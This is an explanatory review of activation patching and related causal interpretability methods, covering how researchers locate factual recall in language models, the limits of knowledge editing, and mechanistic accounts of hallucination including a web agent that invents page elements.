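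Suppose that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know which activations carry the information that leads to this answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this example to describe the method. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
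2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a version without the key information. This can be another sentence, such as "The Colosseum is in", or the original sentence with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". "Paris" becomes much less probable.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted version again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers then continue as normal from this mixture.

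Say that the probability of "Paris" is 0.70 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.46 in the patched run. The total effect of the corruption is

TE = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted) = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60,

and the indirect effect of the restored activation is

IE = *P*(patched) − *P*(corrupted) = 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36.

The patch therefore recovers 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%, of the loss. The two terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the paths through which it acts. The corruption affects the answer through thousands of activations, and the indirect effect estimates how much of that effect passes through the one the researcher restored.

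The researcher usually repeats the third run for every layer and token position and plots the results as a grid. The percentages in the grid don't have to add up to 100%. If the information passes through layer 10 and then layer 15 at the same token, restoring the activation at either layer could recover 60%.

Some parts of the grid are bound to show a large effect. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's vector at the last token, so restoring that vector always brings back exactly 0.70. If the corruption changed only one token, restoring that token's vector before the first layer would undo the corruption. The results between these two points are the informative ones, because they show how far the information has travelled from the name of the landmark towards the end of the sentence.

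### The original experiment

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced this form of the method, which they called "causal tracing", in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their main example was the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 factual sentences that it completed correctly. To corrupt a sentence, they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, and they ran each test with ten random draws of the noise.

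The noise cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. The largest effects fell in two places. One was in the late layers at the last token of the sentence, which is unsurprising for the reason given above. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which for "Space Needle" is the final piece of "Needle". Restoring the single vector at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at about the same place, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

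Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant fact to the last token of the sentence.

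These are averages, and some sentences don't fit the pattern. In a sentence about the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early site in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the model in the web-agent study). They also found a weaker, more spread-out version in two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right.

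### Noise or a matched prompt

All of these results came from corrupting the input with noise. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched prompts, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower sentence with the Colosseum one. They made 145 pairs of factual sentences and restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. With noise, they saw the clear peak around layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported. With matched prompts, the peak hardly stood out. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

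The results may differ partly because the two corruptions remove different information. In the Colosseum sentence, the subject is still a famous landmark in a European capital, so patching finds only the activations that distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Noise removes nearly all information about the subject, so patching can restore missing information at more activations.

A more worrying explanation is that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. To test this, Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads in this model, called "name movers", that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On clean sentences, these heads gave 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John"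 to "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally determine where the name movers attend. This recovered the full effect (104%) after corruption with the matched prompt, but only 49% after corruption with noise. The noise had evidently disrupted something else upstream of the name movers, so a researcher who used it would have underestimated the importance of the restored heads. Zhang and Nanda describe this evidence as tentative and don't conclude that results from noise are wrong. On some arithmetic problems, matched prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did.

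The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues got similar patterns with several kinds of noise, but when they made the noise much weaker, the model still answered well and patching had little to restore. A matched prompt avoids the need to choose a noise level and provides a specific wrong answer, "Rome", to compare with "Paris".

### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

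Patching also works in the other direction. The researcher can run the model on the clean sentence and insert an activation from the corrupted run to see whether the right answer disappears. This tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the answer, while restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

The two tests can give different results for the same component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer writes "Prize" if it finds both words there. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Restoring the head's clean output in the corrupted run does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, so the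 head looks irrelevant even though the circuit depends on it. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize". Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run at either component breaks the answer, so this test finds both.

If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

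Real models contain this kind of redundancy. In the sentences about John and Mary, disabling a name mover causes another head, which normally contributes little, to take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which this backup replaced about 70% of the disabled component's contribution. A component that normally adds 1.0 to the answer's score would then appear to add only 0.3. Disabling one component at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much each contributes in the normal run.

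When the corrupted prompt has its own answer, patching can make an activation look necessary when it isn't. An activation from the Colosseum sentence may promote "Rome" as well as lack the information for "Paris". In that case, the inserted activation can suppress the right answer even if the model could have produced it without the original activation.

Patching in both directions gives stronger evidence than patching in one. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told Llama 2 70B to answer true-or-false questions either honestly or dishonestly, then swapped the outputs of 46 attention heads between the two kinds of run. On questions about scientific facts, the model was right 96.2% of the time when told to be honest and 4.4% of the time when told to lie. Patching the heads' outputs from honest runs into dishonest runs raised accuracy to 83.0%, and patching the other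 way lowered accuracy in honest runs to 19.5%.

Those heads are in five neighbouring layers. Patching every head in those layers was less effective than patching the 46 alone, restoring accuracy only to 64%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads counteract the change. They chose the 46 heads using 50 of the scientific questions and a single pair of prompts. Patching the same heads also raised the lying model's accuracy on five other topics, to between 40% and 72%, so the effect extended beyond the data used to find the heads, though it was weaker there.

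Even here, the heads are sufficient only to produce the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Both runs contain the same statement, and the rest of the model must still compute whether it is true.

### Probability or logit difference

The indirect effect in the Eiffel Tower example is a change in probability, which is easy to understand but can be misleading. A language model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Components add to these scores, and the same addition can have very different effects on the probability. Raising the score of "Paris" by 2 takes its probability from 0.002 to about 0.015, or from 0.27 to about 0.73. A component could therefore look much more important in the second case even though it adds the same amount to the score in both.

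Many researchers use the logit difference instead:

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome).

They usually divide the amount the patch recovers by the total drop caused by the corruption, as with probabilities. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch recovers (1 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 60%. A component that raises the scores of all cities equally doesn't affect this measure, which helps when the aim is to find the components that distinguish Paris from Rome.

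The choice of metric can change which parts of a model seem important. Zhang and Nanda used matched factual prompts to compare the feed-forward effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. The last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. The last token may therefore have stood out in the original experiment partly because that experiment measured effects by probability.

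Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two heads that noticeably lower the score of "Mary". The matched corruption had already reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, measuring probability missed one of the two heads, while measuring the logit difference found both.

The logit difference also has a weakness. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favours "Rome", so any patch that damages the model in general may lower the score of "Rome" and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two scores separately and trying several measures, since they take little compute once the runs are complete.

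### One component, several layers or a path

A researcher can patch anything from a whole residual stream vector down to a single neuron. Larger patches are more likely to have an effect, but they make it harder to tell which part produced it.

Meng and colleagues restored windows of ten layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of three, five and ten feed-forward layers and compared each window's effect with the sum of the effects of restoring its layers one by one. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum. The layers may do something together that none of them does alone, or restoring the whole window may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, a peak at the window centred on layer 17 doesn't mean that layer 17 holds the fact.

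Ordinary patching also doesn't show how a restored component affects the output. Suppose that restoring head A raises the probability of "Paris". A may raise it directly, or it may only pass information to head B, which then raises it. Restoring A changes everything that depends on it, so the probability rises in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by sending A's restored value to only one chosen component, while every other component still receives A's corrupted value. If restoring the path from A to B brings back the answer and restoring the direct path from A to the output does not, A affects the answer through B.

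Meng and colleagues similarly restored a vector at the last token of the subject while keeping that token's later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The early vectors evidently act through the feed-forward layers in the middle. This result supports the proposed mechanism better than the original grid does, because it shows an order of steps as well as a location.

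### Attribution patching

Patching every activation separately takes many runs. A ten-token sentence in GPT-2 XL has 480 combinations of layer and token, and testing each attention head multiplies that number again. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once from the slope of the output:

estimated effect = (*a*(clean) − *a*(corrupted)) · ∂*M*/∂*a*.

Here *a* is an activation and *M* is the measure, such as the logit difference. The derivative is calculated on the corrupted run and shows how much *M* changes when each number in *a* changes slightly. The method needs one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces derivatives during training.

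Attribution patching's estimate is accurate only if the output changes almost linearly between the corrupted and clean values. In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose the patch raises the score of "Paris" by 2.04 relative to all other tokens, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.46. At a probability of 0.10, the slope is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 per unit of score. Attribution patching would estimate the effect as 0.09 × 2.04 = 0.18, half the actual effect of 0.36. Measuring the logit difference instead of the probability would avoid this particular error.

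Attention can cause a larger error in the approximation. A head that already gives nearly all of its attention to one token hardly responds to a tiny change, so its slope is close to zero, even if the full replacement would shift its attention to other tokens. The approximation is generally safer for small pieces, such as one head's output, than for a whole residual stream vector that differs greatly between the two runs. It also estimates each effect separately, so it misses effects that components produce only in combination. A sensible use is to shortlist components and then run full activation patching on them.

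Related methods have given mixed results. Meng and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average slopes along a path, and got a scattered pattern that did not include the early site. Park and Jo multiplied each activation by its slope and found the same site they had found with patching.

### Does the location of a fact show where to change it?

Meng and colleagues changed facts in a model at the place where patching suggested it recalls them. Their method, ROME, alters the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. The edits worked best at about the layers and token that patching had identified, and the researchers took this as confirmation that patching had found where the model recalls facts.

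In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the match held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability they could recover by patching a given layer. They then edited the fact at that layer and scored how close the probability of the new, false answer came to 1. If patching showed where to edit, the edits should have worked better at layers with larger patching effects.

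The patching results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for patching to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for the patching results to explain, but they still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

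Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Patching may therefore correctly locate the information during a normal run and still be a poor guide to which layer to edit. At a coarser level, patching did identify the best token at which to edit, which is the last token of the subject.

Later work has mostly supported this conclusion. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the site that patching identified but didn't match it exactly, so they chose the layers by trial and error. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the layer changes with the wording of a single fact. In GPT-2 XL, patching located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city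 of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These examples are hand-picked, and the results still tended to fall in the same broad region of the model.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned whether a successful edit shows where a model represents a behaviour. They started with an earlier method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 attention heads, chosen from 1,024 using probes. With the original, fairly crude shift, those heads did much better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the change for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well, and nearly as well as training all the heads. Of 24 heads they tested individually, five were about as effective as the whole set of 16. At most one of those five could be the single place where the model represents truthfulness, so a successful edit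 is weak evidence that a researcher has found that place.

An intervention that stops an agent from hallucinating a search field may not act on the part of the model that normally causes the error. Patching may also identify a part that is not the best place to intervene.

### What the method needs

A patching experiment needs two comparable prompts that differ in one respect, and that difference determines which components the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. The experiment cannot detect components that do the same thing in both runs, such as recognising that a place should come next, however important they are.

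The tokens also have to line up, because the researcher copies an activation from one position to the same position in the other run. If one landmark's name is a token longer than the other's, every later token shifts by one position. Zhang and Nanda used replacements of equal length. Campbell and colleagues patched only the last 25 tokens, which come after the instructions that differ.

These conditions are easy to meet with a five-word sentence but much harder with an agent. If a researcher compares a run that invents a search field on one website with a run that clicks a real link on another, the task, the page and the history all differ, and a successful patch could have restored any of them. To isolate a single difference, it would be better to keep the page and replace one entry in the list of actions with another of the same length, since deleting the entry would shift every later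 token. The output is also harder to score because an action consists of many tokens. The researcher has to find the point where the two runs' outputs first diverge, for example where one continues with "Search" and the other with "Shop".

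## What have causal methods found about why models make up facts?

Causal experiments on question answering have produced two main accounts of hallucination. In the first, the model answers a question because it recognises a name in it, even though it lacks the fact requested. In the second, the prompt contains the right information, but what the model learned in training outweighs it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

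Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Each *d*ⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *a*ⱼ is how active it is. For any one activation, nearly all the *a*ⱼ are zero. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can name.

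The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each feature's score was the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, so a feature that worked only for films would not be chosen. They chose an unknown-name feature in the same way. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

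Steering showed that these features can affect refusals. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction to the chat version of the model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model then invented facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-name direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream also greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so the experiment is better evidence of what these directions can do than of how much they affect a normal run.

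Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to copy activations from questions about known names into questions about unknown ones, and found late attention heads that carry facts from the name to the end of the question. These heads attended more to known names. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name even when it was known. Recognizing a name therefore seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts about it, as well as whether the model refuses to answer.

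### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model whose feed-forward layers consist of 30 million features, and used it to map which features raise or lower others on a given prompt. They then checked the map by changing those features in the real model.

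When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball". The map showed a group of "can't answer" features that any chat prompt activates, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the refusal. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed it, and the model answered "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport.

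The same mechanism can explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation has four steps:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the known-name and known-answer features, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's does.
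3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. The model no longer refuses, so it gives a plausible answer, in this case a well-known paper from Karpathy's field.

To test the third step, they strongly suppressed the known-name and known-answer features. The "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually refused to answer. Conversely, the model had declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but made one up when they activated the known-answer features. The fourth step is their interpretation, and they report no test of how the model chose which paper to name.

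This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it is common. Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present come from those successes. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, although the simplest version of the account predicts that it would. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

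### Recall is not the same as truth

If recognising a name stops a model from refusing, errors about familiar names may look much like correct answers inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by having Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete factual sentences. A model may wrongly write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text, but it has no such association to draw on if it writes that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

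The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% for Mistral. Associated errors were more common for popular subjects, making up about 29% of Llama's errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views.

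The researchers then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives their AUCs.

| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
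| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Their attention result partly follows from their method, because they had already used attention to sort the errors. But corrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

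The 16% figure depends heavily on the threshold, which is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must therefore fall below it too, even though the model presumably recalled most of them. With a lower threshold, more of the errors would count as "associated".

The share of associated errors could also be higher in a chat model that has learned to refuse. When the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate associated errors from correct answers at all. Applying these rates to the original counts would leave about 1,330 unassociated errors and 1,010 associated ones, so associated errors would make up about 43% of the total. This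 is a rough calculation for one model, but it suggests that errors like the Karpathy one become a larger share of the remaining errors as models get better at refusing questions about unfamiliar names.

### Do uncertainty and recall share components?

A model could have one set of components for recalling a fact and another for judging whether it knows the fact. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this division in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 32 times, then trained a linear probe on its activations at the end of the question to predict the share of correct answers. They used the probe's prediction as a measure of the model's confidence.

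They then used activation patching and recorded two results for each patch: the probability *m* of the correct answer and the probe's score *p*. To corrupt a question, they replaced the vectors for the subject's tokens with zeros. If recall and confidence depend on the same components, restoring an activation should recover the same fraction of both:

(*m*(restored) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)) = (*p*(restored) − *p*(corrupted)) / (*p*(clean) − *p*(corrupted)).

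For example, a patch that recovers half of the lost probability should also recover half of the drop in the probe's score. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in *m* across patches. In 403 of 414 tests, it did significantly better than the same prediction with the locations shuffled.

Teplica and colleagues also turned off whole attention and feed-forward layers, one at a time. Changes in the probe's score still predicted changes in accuracy better than chance for 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but typically explained only about a third of the variation. Some patches also affected the probe's score and the model's answers differently. On a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's score but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which was also "Google". Teplica and colleagues suggest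 that some components discourage the model from copying words out of the question.

They conclude that confidence and recall largely use the same parts of the model. This is convincing for whole layers and token positions, but the same layers could contain one group of features that retrieves the answer and another that promotes a refusal, as Lindsey and colleagues describe. Recall and confidence both require information about the subject, so removing that information would harm both, and restoring it would help both, even if their mechanisms were separate. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73 before the model answered. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, so it may represent uncertainty more directly than recognition of a name does.

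### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the source of hallucinations at a much finer level. A neuron is a single unit inside a feed-forward layer, and a model has hundreds of thousands of them or more. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in ten out of ten attempts and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer:

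contribution = ‖*h*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where *h* is the layer's output and *h*ⱼ is the part that comes from neuron *j*. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which they named H-Neurons, made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000. On new trivia answers, they detected hallucinations with an accuracy of 70 to 84%, compared with 56 to 68% for the same number of random neurons.

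To test what these neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to comply, with hallucination as one result, but none of the four tests measured ordinary factual errors.

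In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing method to find nine hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Turning these neurons off lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. They count this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but accuracy should have risen if the neurons were simply causing errors. The model may have guessed less often and so lost some lucky correct answers, but the researchers scored refusals as wrong answers, so their results can't confirm this.

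They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron, so the selected neurons are not special. An L1 penalty tends to pick one neuron from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, but a classifier trained on trivia still detected errors on biomedical questions with an AUC of 0.87, so the signal is more general than the neurons used to read it.

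H-Neurons may also partly track whether the model recognises the subject. In four of the six models, Gao and colleagues detected hallucinations more accurately on questions about things the researchers had invented than on ordinary trivia, with up to 97% accuracy. Testing only errors about familiar names would show whether these neurons detect more than a failure to recognise the subject.

### Stored knowledge against supplied text

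These explanations all concern facts that the model has to remember. The invented search field is a different kind of error, because the prompt listed every valid action. The closest account from question answering is *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024), which studied answers based on supplied documents. Its detector, discussed earlier, transferred poorly to new data, but the mechanism behind it could still be correct.

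Sun and colleagues focused on two sets of components in Llama 2 7B. "Copying heads" are attention heads whose weights tend to make the model repeat the tokens they attend to. "Knowledge FFNs" are late feed-forward layers that seem to add information from training. According to Sun and colleagues, the model hallucinates when these layers add too much stored knowledge, and when the copying heads don't attend to the relevant text or the model loses the information they retrieved.

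They measured the contribution of stored knowledge by applying the logit lens just before and after each feed-forward layer and calculating how much the predicted next token changed. In the late layers, this change was larger for hallucinated answers. They measured the use of the documents by comparing the final-layer activation of each generated token with those of the document tokens that a head attended to most. This similarity was higher in truthful answers for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. But a hallucination is by definition an answer that departs from the documents, so it would probably be less similar to them regardless of what the heads did.

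Interventions provide better evidence. Sun and colleagues took truthful answers and made two changes in separate tests:

- They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, so the heads no longer read from the relevant places. As a control, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers.
- They multiplied the output of five knowledge FFNs by ten. As a control, they did the same to feed-forward layers next to them.

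They measured how much less probable each change made the truthful answer. Both changes had a much larger effect than their controls.

These components evidently matter for producing a truthful answer, but the tests don't show that they cause hallucinations. An intervention could make a truthful answer less probable by making a false one more probable, or by damaging the model's ability to write. Multiplying a layer's output by ten could easily cause such damage.

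Sun and colleagues also tested their account more directly by trying to correct hallucinations. Whenever their detector's score was high, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge FFNs. Hallucinations were somewhat less common in the new answers than in the originals, according to a comparison by GPT-4o. But because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

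Sun and colleagues also found that in 77.5% of the hallucinations they examined, the model's attention was on the relevant part of the document, according to GPT-4o. If so, misplaced attention would explain at most about a quarter of the cases. In the rest, the model seems to have found the information and lost it later. They suspect heads that suppress copying, but did not test this. Aghzal and colleagues later tried a similar intervention on their web agent.

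### Which explanations compete?

The familiarity and competition accounts can both be true, since one concerns missing facts and the other concerns facts in the prompt. They may even work together, because a model has more stored knowledge about a familiar subject, and that knowledge could override a document about it.

Researchers know little about how many hallucinations each account explains. Cheang and colleagues come closest with their figure of 16% for associated errors, but they didn't test whether a suppressed refusal caused those errors. Lindsey and colleagues traced this mechanism in one natural example. To estimate how common it is, researchers could collect a large sample of ordinary errors, suppress the known-name features in each, and count how many turn into refusals. They would also need to do this for correct answers, because an intervention that made the model refuse everything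 would appear to explain every error.

The over-compliance account is harder to reconcile with the competition account. In one of Gao and colleagues' four tests, a model failed if it followed misleading text in its prompt, and models failed less often when the researchers turned H-Neurons down. In Sun and colleagues' account, following the supplied text prevents hallucination. Turning H-Neurons down could therefore make a model less likely to invent a fact from memory, but more likely to ignore a correct document. This could harm a web agent, which avoids inventing actions only by keeping to the list in its prompt.

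## Why does patching only partly explain a web agent's invented action?

Aghzal and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and of its prompt that cause it to invent page elements. They found that the list of available actions affects the invented action, and that the attention heads in layer 22 help the model choose valid actions. They found no small set of components that they could adjust to correct the error reliably, and concluded that the computation is distributed across many components and positions. That may be right, but several of their experiments would probably have given similar results even if the error had a local cause.

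### Localisation and a stable baseline

Successful patching experiments usually rely on two assumptions. The first, localisation, is that a small set of components and token positions within a single step accounts for the behaviour. This holds well for simple grammar, such as when a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". The two prompts differ only at the subject, so a researcher knows where to start and can trace the information from there to the verb. But a web agent's prompt contains a task, a history, a page description and a list of actions, and nobody knows in advance which of them led to "Search".

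The second assumption is a stable baseline, which Aghzal and colleagues call stationarity. The compared runs should differ in only one respect, but an agent's history grows after every action, and the page usually changes too. Activations from the second and fifth steps of a run therefore come from different prompts.

Aghzal and colleagues add a third assumption in their position paper, that nothing outside the model affects the outcome. A live website can violate this assumption, since the same click may work one day and fail the next. The problem matters little for invented elements, because the harness checks each action against the list in the prompt.

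An experiment may fail to find a local cause because none exists or because the experiment could not detect it. The researchers acknowledge in the position paper that they tried only some of the available methods, and they do not rule out that another method could do better.

### One component at a time

The first experiments started from valid actions, at the point where the model begins the selector's value. Aghzal and colleagues multiplied the output of one feed-forward layer by ten, or added random noise to the output of one attention head, and measured

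Δ*P* = *P*(valid token, normal run) − *P*(valid token, altered run).

A large positive Δ*P* means that the change made the valid action much less likely. Most heads and most feed-forward layers had little effect.

Some changes did a lot of damage when the model wrote out the whole value, and amplifying feed-forward layer 15 broke every valid action in the sample. One value, `interface jsx-326752785 wiki-section bold underlined`, became "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros. But natural errors such as "Search make, model, or keyword" are well formed and make sense as a plan. Aghzal and colleagues infer from this difference that no individual component contributes significantly to inventing elements.

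The difference looks less sharp in the paper's other examples. Amplifying layer 15 turned another value into "guides", and amplifying layer 26 turned a third into "discussion". A milder change to layer 20 and one attention head turned "job-seekers" into "for-job-seekers". All three outputs are well formed. The last looks like a copying error, which the study's definition also counts as a hallucination. The paper doesn't report how many altered outputs were garbled.

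The inference also has a logical gap. Suppose that one feed-forward layer adds "Search" to the residual stream whenever a task calls for searching and the page has no search box. In a valid run, that layer adds something else, so multiplying its output by ten would not amplify "Search". The experiment would damage the action without producing "Search", even though this one layer causes the error when it occurs without intervention. A better test would insert the layer's output from a hallucinating run into a valid one.

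Tenfold amplification may also mainly measure how much disturbance the model can tolerate. For example, amplifying layer 20 tended to raise the probability of the first valid token. But when the researchers multiplied both layer 20 and one attention head by five, 73.6% of valid actions broke. Multiplying layer 20 by three and the same head by ten broke only 22.7%, so layer 20 seems to have caused most of the failures. Amplifying a layer can evidently make the first token more likely and still ruin the rest of the action.

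*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) shows how to check whether an intervention damages a model generally. Bellam used patching to pick the ten attention heads that seemed to matter most when an agent had to identify the code to change. Bellam then replaced those heads' outputs with their averages on 100 tasks, and did the same to random heads from the same layers. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, well-formed tool calls fell from 93 to zero, so it was impossible to tell whether the heads carried the answer or the model had broken. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 98 calls were still well formed. Hits on the right code fell from 65 to 49, compared with 66 for the random heads, so the chosen heads had a specific effect.

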